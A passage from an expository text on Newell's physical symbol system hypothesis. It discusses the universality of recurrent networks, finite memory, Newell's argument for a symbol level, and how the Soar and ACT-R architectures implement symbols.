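| Recurrent network | yes, in its activation | with suitable weights | yes | with suitable weights | with suitable weights and enough precision |

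### Why the class is wide

The definition admits systems that have little in common physically, because any universal machine can simulate any other. If a machine built from unfamiliar parts can simulate Newell's model machine SS, then during the simulation it contains patterns that do everything the symbols of SS do. The definition requires only these functions, so the machine qualifies.

Neither neural hardware nor parallel operation excludes a system from the definition. Newell and colleagues' list of universal formalisms includes the networks of idealised neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, in which each neuron fires only if its input reaches a threshold. By including these networks, they accepted that a symbol system can consist of neurons. Their chapter also describes the human brain as a highly parallel network that processes continuous signals, and treats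 this network as the level that implements the symbol level, much as circuits do in a computer.

The 1989 list includes McCulloch and Pitts's neurons, but a network of n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing, which makes it a finite automaton. Wells points out that McCulloch and Pitts claimed the power of a Turing machine only for a network "furnished with a tape" and able to read and write on it. Allowing an unlimited number of neurons also gives that power. A computer's processor is also a finite network, made of logic gates, and depends on a separate memory. The 1989 list establishes that neurons are suitable parts for a universal machine, but a particular network of them may not be universal.

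Calling any formalism on the list universal means that at least one machine of that kind is universal. Most Turing machines, for example, do a single job. The chapter can therefore count neural networks among the universal machines and still call the connectionist architectures of its day nonsymbolic. Whether a network is a symbol system depends on how a person, training or evolution has organised it.

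### A universal network with a fixed number of units

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network can be universal without a tape and without an unlimited supply of neurons. In the theorem of Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, each unit holds a rational number between 0 and 1, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. At every step, all the units update at once according to the rule

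xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + bᵢ u(t) + cᵢ)

Here xⱼ(t) is the value of unit j at time t, aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from j to i, u(t) is the input, and bᵢ and cᵢ are constants. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything lower into 0 and anything higher into 1. The theorem states that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some finite network of this kind with rational weights computes it too. If the Turing machine takes T steps, the network takes about 4T steps, plus a number proportional to the length of the input.

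The proof stores the whole tape in two numbers. The part of the tape to the left of the machine's head can be treated as a stack, in which only the top symbol is accessible, and so can the part to the right. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts a symbol on the other. Siegelmann and Sontag write each stack as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. If q is the value of a stack and s is a stored 0 or 1, the operations are:

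- Put s on top: q becomes q/4 + (2s + 1)/4.
- Read the top: σ(4q − 2).
- Remove s from the top: q becomes 4q − (2s + 1).
- Check whether the stack is empty: σ(4q) is 0 if it is and 1 if it is not.

A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has the value 3/4 + 1/16, or 13/16. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25, which σ cuts to 1, the correct symbol. Removing the top symbol gives 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, the value of a stack holding a single 0. Each operation uses only multiplication by a constant, addition and σ, so ordinary units can perform it. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the values of stacks that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. In plain binary, two such stacks could have values so close that this simple reading operation would fail.

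The remaining units represent the machine's control. The universal machine in Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) needed almost 100,000 units. The 1992 version needs 1,058, and Siegelmann and Sontag later reduced the number to 886. A network's computational power depends more on the kind of weight than on the number of units. As summarised in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), networks with whole-number weights are equivalent to finite automata, and those with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Networks with arbitrary real weights could compute even functions that no Turing machine can, because a single weight could hold an infinite amount of information. Siegelmann and Sontag used rational numbers to keep their networks within ordinary computation.

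The theorem assumes unlimited precision and no noise. No physical network meets either condition, so a brain could hardly store a tape in this way. Each stored symbol takes up two binary digits, and the usual 64-bit number on a computer has 53 significant binary digits, so a stack in one unit can hold about 26 symbols before it starts to lose those at the bottom. Removing a symbol multiplies the value by four, along with any error that noise has introduced, so ten removals in a row make an error about a million times larger.

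The other assumption is unlimited time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that practical recurrent networks usually take one step per input item, while the theorem lets them run for as long as the computation requires. The theorem does not hold without these two assumptions. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that recurrent networks with threshold units, limited precision and a constant number of steps per input recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. According to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Korsky and colleagues proved that limited precision also reduces networks with ReLU units, which are common in practice, to finite automata.

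The theorem also does not address learning. Siegelmann and Sontag derived the weights from the table of the machine they wanted to imitate, and a network trained on examples may never arrive at similar ones. They proved that continuous values, parallel updating and a fixed number of simple units are compatible with universality. Being a network therefore does not disqualify a system from being a symbol system, but the proof gives no reason to think that a particular network, or the brain, is one. A real network can also spread its memory over many low-precision units, as a computer does with its bits, instead of packing it into two. Its only limit is then the size of the memory.

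### Finite memory

That limit applies to everything in the table that anyone has built. For example, an automaton with 100 states cannot always tell whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. Rows of 0 to 100 opening brackets make 101 cases, so at least two of them, say 40 brackets and 70, must leave the automaton in the same state. If 40 closing brackets follow, it must give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong.

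A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, though the number is about twenty billion digits long, so the same argument applies. Strictly speaking, the laptop is a finite automaton and not universal. The same is true of a brain if it has a limited number of distinguishable states. If symbol systems must be universal, then none exist, and the hypothesis that people are symbol systems is false for the uninteresting reason that people have finitely many states.

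Wells proposes that the missing memory is outside the head, with the brain as a finite automaton and the surroundings as its tape. A person doing long division on paper would then form a Turing machine together with the paper. This describes written arithmetic well, but it gives up Newell's claim that the symbol system is inside the person. It also leaves the memory finite, because the supply of paper is limited.

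Newell and colleagues counted memory as part of the system and relaxed the requirement of universality, on the grounds that life is finite too and that flexibility declines gradually. This is a good reply for limits on memory because the loss is easy to describe. A computer with a million cells can still do every computation that needs a million cells or fewer, and adding memory extends that range without changing the computer's design.

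Missing abilities are harder to assess, as the model machine SS illustrates. Suppose that someone removes both of its conditional operators, exit-if and continue-if. The robot that pushes closed doors could still choose between pushing and waiting. It could keep a small expression that pairs "closed" with PUSH and "open" with WAIT, look up whatever the camera reports, and write the result into the last line of its own program, to be executed when control reaches that line. It would only be a little slower. Removing the single operator write would do more damage, because the robot could no longer record anything in an existing expression and this method would fail. The damage therefore depends on what the remaining operators can do in combination, not on how many are missing. Without the theory of approximate universality that Newell and colleagues admitted was missing, "close enough to universal"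 has no exact meaning.

Their appeal to a finite life also weakens the case for excluding lookup tables. A finite life contains a finite number of situations, so a large enough table could supply the right response to all of them. The definition was supposed to exclude such a table, but finite memory can't be the reason, since computers have finite memory too and are admitted. In principle, no finite record of inputs and outputs can distinguish a computer from a lookup table, because some table would produce the same record.

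We can tell them apart by looking inside. Imagine two machines in a shop that sells twenty items and limits each customer to one of each. Both give the correct total for any basket. The first stores twenty prices and a short program that looks up each item and adds its price to the total. The second stores a table with a row for each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible baskets. When the price of bread goes up, the first machine needs one change, while the second needs 524,288, because half of the possible baskets contain bread. If the shop adds an item, the first machine needs one more price and the second needs another 1,048,576 rows.

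These changes show that the first machine has separately modifiable memory and symbols that give access to it. One can test for interpretation similarly, by storing a new instruction, such as a discount on baskets of more than five items, and checking whether the machine's existing mechanisms carry it out. A machine that fails this test can only look up prices and do arithmetic with them. LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition* explains that symbol systems are finite devices with an infinite variety of potential behaviour because their operations are recursive, meaning they can work on their own results. A computer has this organisation even though its memory is finite, but the table lacks it however many rows it has.

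The definition can therefore admit or exclude systems by their organisation, but it does not exclude a system for being a finite automaton. Every finite machine, including the one with the twenty prices, has a complete list of states and transitions. Calling it a finite automaton describes how its states follow one another, while calling it a symbol system also describes how each state is made up of parts. A machine can fit both descriptions, which weakens a contrast that Wells takes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that thinking must transform structured expressions and could not consist of the state transitions of an automaton. A laptop transforms structured expressions by means of such transitions. Wells correctly observes that a trained network with fixed weights is a finite automaton, with up to kⁿ states if it has n units with k levels each, but this leaves open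 whether the network is a symbol system.

A machine's behaviour can still provide indirect evidence of how it works if its size is known. A table of replies to every twenty-word sequence from a vocabulary of a thousand words would need 10⁶⁰ rows, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A machine the size of a head that replies sensibly to such a range of sentences must therefore compute its replies from something more compact. It need not be a symbol system, however, since a feedforward network can also respond to new inputs without storing an answer to each.

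The distinction based on organisation is also unclear. A shop machine could store the prices and also keep a table of totals for the most popular baskets, and the definition's phrase "at some grain size" does not specify how large the interdependent parts of a memory may be. Engineers can settle most doubts about a computer by consulting its design. Nobody designed the brain, and a neural network's weights come from training rather than from a designer, so researchers have to discover which parts of either system's state can vary separately and whether any of them direct its operations.

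## Newell's argument in Unified Theories of Cognition

Nobody in 1990 could inspect a brain to see which parts of its state varied separately, so Newell argued from what people can do. According to Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a page of course notes on the book's third chapter, his case depends on the "arbitrary adaptiveness" that people seem to show. They can learn to behave in almost any way a situation requires, even if none of their ancestors met anything like it. For example, people learn to direct air traffic and write software well, though evolution did not prepare them for either.

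The argument runs through the book's second and third chapters and has six steps:

1. People can make their behaviour depend on their situation in an open-ended variety of ways.
2. Much of this behaviour concerns things that are absent, past or still to come, so people need representations of them.
3. A special-purpose representing material works only for changes that its own physical behaviour happens to match. No stock of such materials can cover an open-ended range of situations.
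4. A neutral medium, which stays as it is until something changes it, can cover such a range if the system can freely compose operations on it.
5. Taken to its limit, the freedom to compose operations is universal computation, and a system with this freedom has the four functions of a symbol system.
6. Therefore the human architecture supports a symbol system.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Newell compares special-purpose materials with a neutral medium, so the argument would be weaker if another kind of representation could handle the same range of situations.

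### The representation law

People plan routes that they have never walked and regret what they did last week. To do this, they need something inside them that corresponds to the absent situation. Newell put the requirement into a formula that he called the representation law:

decode[encode(T)(encode(X))] = T(X)

X is a situation outside the system and T is a change to it. The system encodes X as an internal structure and T as an internal operation. It then applies the operation to the structure and decodes the result into a prediction or an action. The law holds if the decoded result matches what T would have done to X in the world.

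Suppose that a robot faces three blocks and considers lifting block A off block B and putting it on block C:

```
X                 A is on B. B and C are on the table.
encode(X)         (A on: B)   (B on: table)   (C on: table)

T                 Lift A and put it on C.
encode(T)         Write C into the "on" role of A.

Internal result   (A on: C)   (B on: table)   (C on: table)
decode            A is on C. Nothing is on B.
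```

If the robot really moves A, it will find A on C and nothing on B, so the law holds. The robot could therefore work out, without touching a block, that the move clears B.

The law can fail for one change and hold for another. Suppose the robot records positions as columns and heights, with B at height 1 in column 1 and A above it at height 2. The robot considers sliding B along the table to column 3 with A still on top. If its internal operation changes only B's column, the record will show A hanging in column 1, but the real A would move with B. The same record works for lifting A off. To handle the slide correctly, the robot needs an operation that also moves whatever is on top of the block. A structure therefore represents a situation only together with the operations that work on it. Newell had made this point in *The Knowledge Level*, where he wrote that a data structure by itself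 is impotent and that the procedures that process it make it represent something.

### From special materials to a neutral medium

The law does not require a computer. A traveller can find the shortest route between two towns with a net of string, in which each knot stands for a town and each piece of string is cut to scale with the road it represents. When the traveller pulls the two towns' knots apart, the first strings to go taut mark the shortest route. Tying the net encodes the roads, pulling it is the internal operation that does the whole search in one movement, and looking for the taut strings decodes the answer.

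The same net fails if some of the roads are one-way, because string pulls equally in both directions. It also can't help an animal decide which mushrooms to eat. Each new kind of problem needs another material whose physics matches it, so an animal that solved every problem this way would need a new organ for each kind.

Newell thought that minds had escaped this difficulty by what he called the Great Move, the change to a "neutral, stable medium". Such a medium only holds distinctions, and all changes come from operations that the system puts together as the problem requires. In the model machine SS, for example, a road can be marked as one-way by adding a single role to its expression, which a route-finding program can check before it considers the road.

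The neutral medium is slower, because a program has to compare routes step by step. Someone also has to compose the operations. Programmers do this for computers, but an animal has to do it for itself, often for a problem that has just come up. It must build a structure that specifies a sequence of operations and then interpret that structure. Newell thus moves from representation to the loop in which a system writes and follows its own instructions.

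### The symbol level and its neighbours

Newell concludes that the brain has a symbol level, an idea of levels he took from computer design. In *The Knowledge Level*, he described a level by the medium it processes, the components that process it, how those components fit together, and the laws that determine how the whole behaves. At the level of a computer's registers and adders, the medium is strings of bits. One level up, at the symbol level, the medium is expressions, and the components are memories and operations. A programmer can work at the symbol level without knowing anything about the circuits, although an engineer can build every part of that level from circuits. In the brain, neural circuits take the place of the registers and adders.

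Most physical systems don't have a computer level. Not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, let alone as a machine that runs programs. A computer level is therefore a real feature of the systems that have one, and in the 1990 book Newell called a system level "a property of nature, and not just something in the head of the observer". This makes his conclusion a claim about neurons, which could be false if the brain's circuits are not organised in a way that produces symbols and operations on them.

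Newell placed the knowledge level above the symbol level. The knowledge level describes an agent only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. Its only law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People use this principle every day. If a friend has promised to come to a restaurant and knows where it is, we can expect to see her there without a theory of her brain.

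Newell argued that no fixed structure in the agent could be its knowledge. A chess player who looks at a position can find out whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could if the bishop moved, whether it could if the rook were gone, and so on with no obvious end. A table of everything the player could know about the position would be infinite, so the player must generate each fact when it is needed. This is another reason to expect a system that can run processes on stored structures. Newell considered the objection that the player and the chess position are both finite. He replied, correctly, that an observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't set a limit to what the player will notice, but this shows only that the observer doesn't know the limit.

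A symbol system only approximates the knowledge level, because limited time and memory prevent it from drawing every conclusion that follows from what it has stored. For example, someone who has just learned a set of axioms does not know all the theorems. Newell thought the knowledge level was good for predicting that people will find the bedroom in their own house, but poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

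Complete information about an agent's knowledge and goals is not always enough to predict its behaviour. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess watches her lover choose between two doors. She knows that a tiger is behind one and her rival is behind the other. She signals to him which to open, and the story ends there. She wants him to live but does not want him to marry her rival, so the principle of rationality does not determine which door she pointed to. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because of cases like this and left their explanation to the symbol level.

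These failures are useful to psychologists because they reveal the architecture. Newell and colleagues pointed out that if the architecture supported the knowledge level perfectly, psychology could ignore it, since goals, knowledge and the task would be enough to explain what people do. Its effects show up in memory errors, slips of the tongue, perceptual illusions and response times. In their view, much of psychology studies the architecture, whether or not psychologists call it that.

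### How little time there is

Newell expected each level of organisation to be roughly ten times slower than the one below it, because a system made of parts has to wait while the parts interact several times. In the book he matched the levels to the following time scale:

| Approximate time | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | neural circuit | retrieving one structure from memory |
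| 100 milliseconds | deliberate act | choosing one response over another |
| 1 second | simple operation | picking up a pen |
| 10 seconds | unit task | correcting one phrase in a manuscript |

Newell put the last three in a cognitive band, where he expected the architecture's effects to be most visible. Over minutes and hours, people have time to think of better methods and correct their mistakes, so their goals and knowledge explain more of what they do. Bowdoin College notes that this could be a reason to study neurons, since they impose the tightest limits, or to ignore them, since those limits matter less for the more interesting kinds of thought.

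Fast responses leave time for only a few neural-circuit steps in a row: about 100 for a driver who brakes one second after a child runs into the road, and about 50 for someone who recognises a face in half a second. This limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence, and millions of circuits could be working in parallel at each step. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, early advocates of connectionist networks, had used the same count in 1982 to argue that the brain must work in parallel.

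A universal machine can easily miss such a deadline. In the earlier sketch, SS needed about ten operations to imitate one step of a Turing machine. If a brain worked this way and each operation took 10 milliseconds, it would imitate ten steps per second. If each operation were a deliberate act of 100 milliseconds, it would imitate one step per second, and the three steps that turned the binary number 11 into 100 would take three seconds.

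Memory causes a similar problem. A Turing machine can reach a distant square only by moving along the tape, so at 10 milliseconds a square it would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to cross a million squares. Newell and colleagues therefore required all of memory to be accessible in roughly constant time, which excludes the Turing machine as a model of human memory. A computer's numbered addresses meet this requirement, and so does a memory that finds items by matching their content. They thought matching better suited to a mind, because addresses work well only after a programmer has planned what to store where. Matching uses whatever the person is already thinking about to find items, so it might suit a learner who has no programmer.

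No architecture can be fast at everything, since any arrangement that speeds up some computations will slow down others. Universality doesn't determine which computations to favour. Neural speed therefore rules out many universal machines, even though they can all compute the same functions.

### The constraints on a mind

In the book, Newell listed thirteen constraints, slightly revised from his 1980 list. He thought a theory of the mind should eventually satisfy all of them together. Newell and colleagues asked what a symbol system contributes to each of the first ten. The table gives their answers, and the entries for the last three follow from the fact that universality implies little about physical construction.

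| Constraint | What universality contributes |
|---|---|
| Behave flexibly as a function of the environment | this is what universality provides |
| Behave adaptively, in pursuit of goals | the system can represent goals and let them decide its actions |
| Operate in real time | nothing |
| Operate in a rich, complex, detailed environment | memory for a lot of knowledge and access to it, but no help with perceiving or moving |
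| Use symbols and abstractions | the ability to manipulate representations |
| Use language, natural and artificial | the same ability |
| Learn from the environment and from experience | the ability to create lasting structures, but not to keep up with events |
| Acquire capabilities through development | unclear, because too little is known about development |
| Live autonomously within a social community | nothing definite |
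| Have self-awareness and a sense of self | nothing definite |
| Be realisable as a neural system | nothing, though networks can be universal |
| Be constructible by the growth of an embryo | nothing |
| Arise through evolution | nothing |

Universality thus guarantees one of the thirteen constraints and gives limited help with five. A machine that can represent goals may still pursue them badly, and one that can store whatever it learns may have no way to tell what is worth learning. Newell and colleagues wrote that an architecture's functions support the requirements but do not ensure that the system meets them.

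The real-time constraint shows most clearly that the requirements are separate. Two machines could compute the same functions even if one were a thousand times too slow to cross a road. To meet this constraint, an architecture needs mechanisms that the proof of universality does not use, such as interrupts and a quick way to judge whether something deserves attention before the system has thought about it. The string net also shows this separation, because it is extremely fast but can do almost nothing.

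### Does flexibility imply universality?

People are flexible, but a system can be very flexible without being universal. In the 1960s, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied programming languages in which the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts. Programs in such a language can do arithmetic, sort names, check proofs and examine a chess position to any chosen number of moves ahead. But these programs all eventually stop, and a universal machine must also be able to run programs that never stop, so the language is not universal.

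A universal machine can also compute some functions that this language cannot. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. But just as no finite record of behaviour can distinguish a computer from a lookup table, nothing people have done could show whether their minds are universal or have this weaker power. The evidence for step 1 of Newell's argument therefore supports great flexibility but does not establish universality.

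Newell and colleagues replied by treating universality as "a simple and elegant way to state what it takes to be flexible", an idealisation that people come close enough to for it to be useful. This is reasonable, but Step 5 links universal computation to symbol systems in the limit, which people do not reach. Without a theory of approximate universality, the link does not automatically apply to creatures that are merely very flexible.

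The argument is stronger if it relies more on how quickly people can start doing something new than on how many things they can do. Someone who hears the rules of an unfamiliar card game can usually play it within minutes, though badly. The instructions could even be the table of a Turing machine, which a patient person can follow with pencil and paper. To follow new instructions, a person has to take in a structure that specifies some behaviour, keep it, and then behave as it specifies. Being able to do this is much closer to direct evidence of interpretation than a long list of human skills.

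It also helps with the most serious gap in Newell's comparison of materials, which is that a trainable network fits neither description. The network's weights determine how it behaves, so they are not a neutral medium in Newell's sense, but training can adapt it to many tasks, so it is not a special-purpose material like string either. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Such a network could acquire one skill after another (or a brain could contain many networks with one skill each) without composing operations.

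Training a network takes many examples, however, whereas a person told to press the left key for red and the right key for green can do it correctly on the first attempt. Slowly learned skills, such as riding a bicycle or recognising accents, could well depend on adjusting weights, so they give Newell's conclusion little support. The ability to follow a new instruction supports it much more, because no connectionist network of 1990 could do this across a wide range of tasks. Language models now can, with their weights fixed, so the ability is no longer evidence against networks in general.

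The argument also raises the question of whether a person's symbol system is part of the architecture or a learned skill. The architecture is supposed to be fixed, but people can follow written rules only after they have learned a language and, usually, been to school. They might acquire a symbol system as a skill that runs on machinery of another kind, just as a computer can run a Lisp interpreter although Lisp is not built into its processor. Newell and colleagues allowed for this by saying that an architecture supports functions and that software can supply nearly all of them, except where speed or reliability requires something built in. The fixed machinery must still make it possible to learn such a skill. Step 6 therefore claims only that the human architecture *supports* a symbol system, which is weaker than claiming that the brain's basic operations are operations on symbols.

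### What is left for universality to explain

Newell and colleagues asked why it matters which architecture people have if every architecture can run any program. Universality would explain why people can take on new tasks at all, but not why one task takes longer than another or why people make one mistake more often than another, because two universal machines can give the same answers with different delays and errors.

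They proposed to look for the architecture where programs have least opportunity to hide it. One such place is the very fast response, which leaves no time for a clever method. Another is any regularity that persists however much the task varies. Their example was the power law of practice, which relates the time T that a person needs for a task to the number of trials N:

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly the person improves. If α is 0.4 and the first trial takes 10 seconds, the tenth will take about 4 seconds and the hundredth about 1.6. Ten times as much practice always reduces the time by the same proportion. The law holds for almost any repeated task, so it may come from the architecture rather than from what people know about particular tasks. The law does not follow from universality, since a universal machine can repeat a program a million times without getting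 any faster. It is therefore evidence about which universal architecture people have, if they have one.

Newell needed to describe a particular architecture in detail, and most of the book does this with Soar. Newell (1992) explained in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* that he offered Soar as an example of a unified theory, not as the only candidate, and that he wanted psychologists to try several. He used Soar to model phenomena ranging from immediate responses and typing to syllogisms and child development.

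Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, argued that Newell had not overcome the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. They also raised a problem they called irrelevant specification. A program will not run until someone has filled in every detail, and many of the details are not part of the theory. When the program then behaves as people do, the match may come from those details rather than from the theory. The problem is worse for universal architectures, because any of them can be programmed to produce the same responses. Only evidence about timing, errors and learning can favour one architecture over another, and only if the theory fixes these in advance. Cooper and Shallice did not conclude that unified theories are impossible.

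Another doubt concerned how uniform the mind is. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, Suppes (1992) suggested that it might instead consist of many distinct modules. Such a mind would be closer to the collection of special-purpose materials that Newell thought must run out.

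## Soar and the architectures that followed it

Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom assumed the opposite of Suppes when they designed Soar. In the version of the late 1980s, one long-term memory, one decision procedure and one learning mechanism serve every task, from pressing a button to solving a syllogism. To model a new task, a researcher adds knowledge to the memory without changing the mechanisms. Soar is a symbol system by Newell's definition, but its four functions look quite different from those of an ordinary computer.

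### How Soar provides the four functions

Soar's long-term memory consists entirely of productions, or if-then rules. These hold facts as well as skills. For example, the rule "if the question is the capital of France, then add Paris" stores a fact. Working memory holds the current goals, incoming perceptions and whatever the productions have added. Each item belongs to a goal and disappears when Soar has finished with that goal. Newell and colleagues estimated that a production is about a hundred times larger than a word of computer memory and about a hundred times smaller than a frame, the large packet of knowledge (everything about birthday parties, for example) that Marvin Minsky had proposed as the unit of human memory.

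Distal access works by matching productions against working memory. Each production's conditions are a symbol, and the combination of items in working memory that satisfies them is its token. A computer address leads to the same cell in any context, while a production can also require a particular context. The word "bank" could bring up money during a conversation about loans and a river during one about fishing, because each meaning is retrieved by a production with a different second condition.

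Soar retrieves a structure and works on it in the same step, whereas an ordinary computer fetches the structure first and then works on it. When a production fires, it adds structures to working memory that depend on what was already there, so remembering always involves some adaptation to the current situation.

Interpretation is the hardest function to find, since Soar's basic design includes no stored list of steps to follow. Soar chooses what to do next through a decision cycle with two phases. In the elaboration phase, all matching productions fire in parallel. Their additions may cause other productions to match, and this continues until no more productions fire. Some of the additions are preferences, which rate an option as acceptable, unacceptable or better than another. The decision procedure then uses the preferences to choose one option, usually an operator. An operator is a step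 from one state to another in a problem space, as a chess move leads from one position to another. Soar treats every task as a search through such a space.

An ordinary computer carries out the next instruction unless its program includes a test at that point. Soar can draw on its whole long-term memory before each decision, so anything stored there could change what it does next. Newell and colleagues observed that an ordinary computer is hard to interrupt, whereas Soar, and presumably a person, is hard to keep focused.

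Soar can also follow an explicit list of instructions, but only if it has productions that read and carry them out. In Soar, following the written rules of a card game is therefore a skill that runs on the architecture, which itself supplies only the decision cycle.

### An impasse and what Soar learns from it

Soar's knowledge will sometimes be insufficient for a decision. Suppose that a robot has to stack block A on block B and block B on block C. This simplified illustration starts with a production that proposes moves, and Soar also has general productions for trying moves out:

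```
Goal:        A on B, B on C
State:       A, B and C are on the table, with nothing on top of them

Production:  IF the goal is to have x on y, and x and y are clear,
             THEN propose moving x onto y, as acceptable
```

1. In the elaboration phase, the production matches twice. It proposes moving A onto B and moving B onto C.
2. Both operators are acceptable and Soar has no preference between them, so the decision procedure cannot choose. This is an impasse.
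3. Soar automatically creates a subgoal, which is to break the tie. Working on a copy of the state, it tries each move. If A goes onto B first, the robot will have to take it off again before it can move B. If B goes onto C first, moving A onto B completes the stack.
4. This comparison produces a preference for moving B onto C. Soar can now make its original decision, so the subgoal disappears along with its temporary contents.
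5. Soar looks back at which items from before the impasse led to the result, and makes them the conditions of a new production, called a chunk:

```
Chunk:       IF the goal is to have x on y and y on z,
             and x, y and z are clear,
             and moving x onto y and moving y onto z are both acceptable,
             THEN prefer moving y onto z
```

The next time this situation occurs, the chunk fires in the elaboration phase and there is no impasse. If the comparison took twenty decision cycles of about 100 milliseconds each, the chunk reduces the time from about two seconds to about a tenth of a second. The chunk also applies more widely than the case that produced it. Colour played no part in the comparison, so the chunk's conditions don't include it and the chunk will work for blocks of any colour.

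Through chunking, Soar builds structures that later direct its own behaviour, which is an example of the loop that makes a symbol system flexible. Chunking goes beyond the definition of a symbol system, which requires only the ability to build such structures, because Soar builds them automatically whenever it resolves an impasse.

Chunking stores only the results of subgoals, which suits a skill that Soar can already work out slowly but not an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's name. To memorise a new item, Soar first had to reconstruct it from things it could already recall. Rosenbloom's memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025), recounts that this method showed how chunking could handle facts without new machinery, but that Soar's developers eventually replaced it with separate memories for facts and new ways of learning them. Even Soar's developers therefore gave up the assumption of a single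 long-term memory.

### Soar and human response times

Newell looked for evidence about the architecture in very fast responses, and Newell and colleagues discussed a well-known experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. A person sees a short list of items, such as H, P and Z, and then a probe, such as Q. The task is to say as quickly as possible whether the probe was on the list. For a list of n items, the average response time is roughly

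T = 400 + 40n milliseconds

which gives 520 milliseconds for three items. This looks like a search through the list at 40 milliseconds per item. But someone who searched until they found the probe would on average check only about half of the list when the probe was on it, so the time per item should be about half as long for "yes" answers as for "no" answers. In fact the two are the same, as if people always went through the whole list.

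In Soar, a production takes about 10 milliseconds and a decision cycle about 100. Choosing an operator for each item would be far too slow, so Soar has to check all the items within a single decision cycle, using one to three productions for each. An elaboration phase continues until no more productions match, which could explain why people keep checking items after they find the probe.

This argument relies on timing rather than a detailed fit to the data. One to three productions take 10 to 30 milliseconds, which is close to 40 milliseconds per item, given how rough the estimates are. But Soar fires all matching productions in parallel. If it checked every item at once, response time would not increase with the length of the list, so the 40-millisecond slope requires productions that somehow fire one after another. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that the timing does not determine the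 exact program.

They applied the same reasoning to Act*, an architecture the psychologist John Anderson published in 1983. A production in Act* takes about 100 milliseconds, which is too long for checking a single item. Anderson's explanation therefore uses one production for "yes", one for "no", and a flow of activation through memory that takes longer when the list is longer. Each architecture rules out some explanations, but the experiment does not show which architecture people have.

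Rosenbloom and Newell originally devised chunking, which became Soar's learning mechanism, to explain the power law of practice, by which people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Small patterns recur often, so a learner soon has chunks for them. Chunks for larger patterns save more time, but those patterns recur less often, so improvement slows. Because Rosenbloom and Newell designed chunking to produce this law, the match is weak evidence for the mechanism. More impressively, chunking also turned out to account for learning from advice, learning which moves to try first and forming abstract plans, for which researchers had previously built separate mechanisms.

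### Two doubts about architectures

Simon's own work suggests that the architecture may explain little. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is complicated because of the pebbles and ridges in its way, and the ant itself may be following simple rules. Simon thought people were similar, and proposed treating most of what they have memorised as part of the environment they adapt to. If he is right, psychologists can explain most of a person's behaviour from the task and what the person knows about it, without a theory like Soar.

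Newell and colleagues accepted much of this. They compared the architecture to biochemistry, which is essential to thought but may have only limited consequences for what someone does next. But they argued that even a few numbers about the architecture are useful. For example, people store about one new chunk in long-term memory every two seconds, so memorising thirty chunks should take about a minute. They added that a shared mechanism can connect activities that seem unrelated, as chunking connects practice with planning.

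The argument from numbers is the stronger of the two because psychologists can use the numbers without accepting Soar or any other complete architecture. The chapter concedes that in 1989 this was almost the only use anyone had made of architectures. Simon's ant is still a good guide to behaviour over hours, but the architecture explains more of what happens in the first second or so.

The other doubt is that a program may behave like a person because of details that are not part of the theory, a problem Cooper and Shallice called irrelevant specification. Soar's matching algorithm, Rete, is an example of such a detail. It saves partial matches so that the program does not have to recompute them on every cycle. On his time scale, Newell treats a match as one retrieval by a neural circuit, however the computer finds it, so Rete is not part of the theory.

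Newell and colleagues had already argued that a complete architecture removes the problem, because a modeller cannot add any processes to it. On this view, everything in a Soar model is a claim about people, including the decision cycle, the impasses and the productions, and each production is supposed to correspond to something the person knows. They added that many of these claims were no doubt false, as with any theory.

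A modeller can't add a second decision procedure to Soar, but can choose which productions to write, and in Sternberg's task how well a model matches human data depends on that choice. Models that learn their own productions leave fewer of these choices to the modeller. After examining Soar's methods, its specification and its agreement with experiments, Cooper and Shallice concluded that it was an impressive body of research but failed as a unified theory. They judged it "ill specified", although Soar's developers had published a specification in 1992 in Z, a mathematical notation for describing what a program must do. Such a specification separates the architecture from the code, but it cannot establish that people's minds work the same way.

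### How ACT-R attaches numbers to symbols

Anderson had combined productions with activation since 1976, and Act* became ACT-R in 1993. Like Soar, ACT-R matches productions against the current situation, but it keeps facts in a separate declarative memory. Its developers call each fact a chunk, a word that means something different in Soar. A fact such as "3 + 4 = 7" is a symbol structure with places for the two addends and the sum. It also has an activation, a number that affects whether and how quickly ACT-R can retrieve it.

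In the standard form of the theory, the activation of fact i is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

The second term adds activation from whatever the person is attending to. Wⱼ is the attention to item j, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its association with the fact. The first term depends on past use:

Bᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ^(−d))

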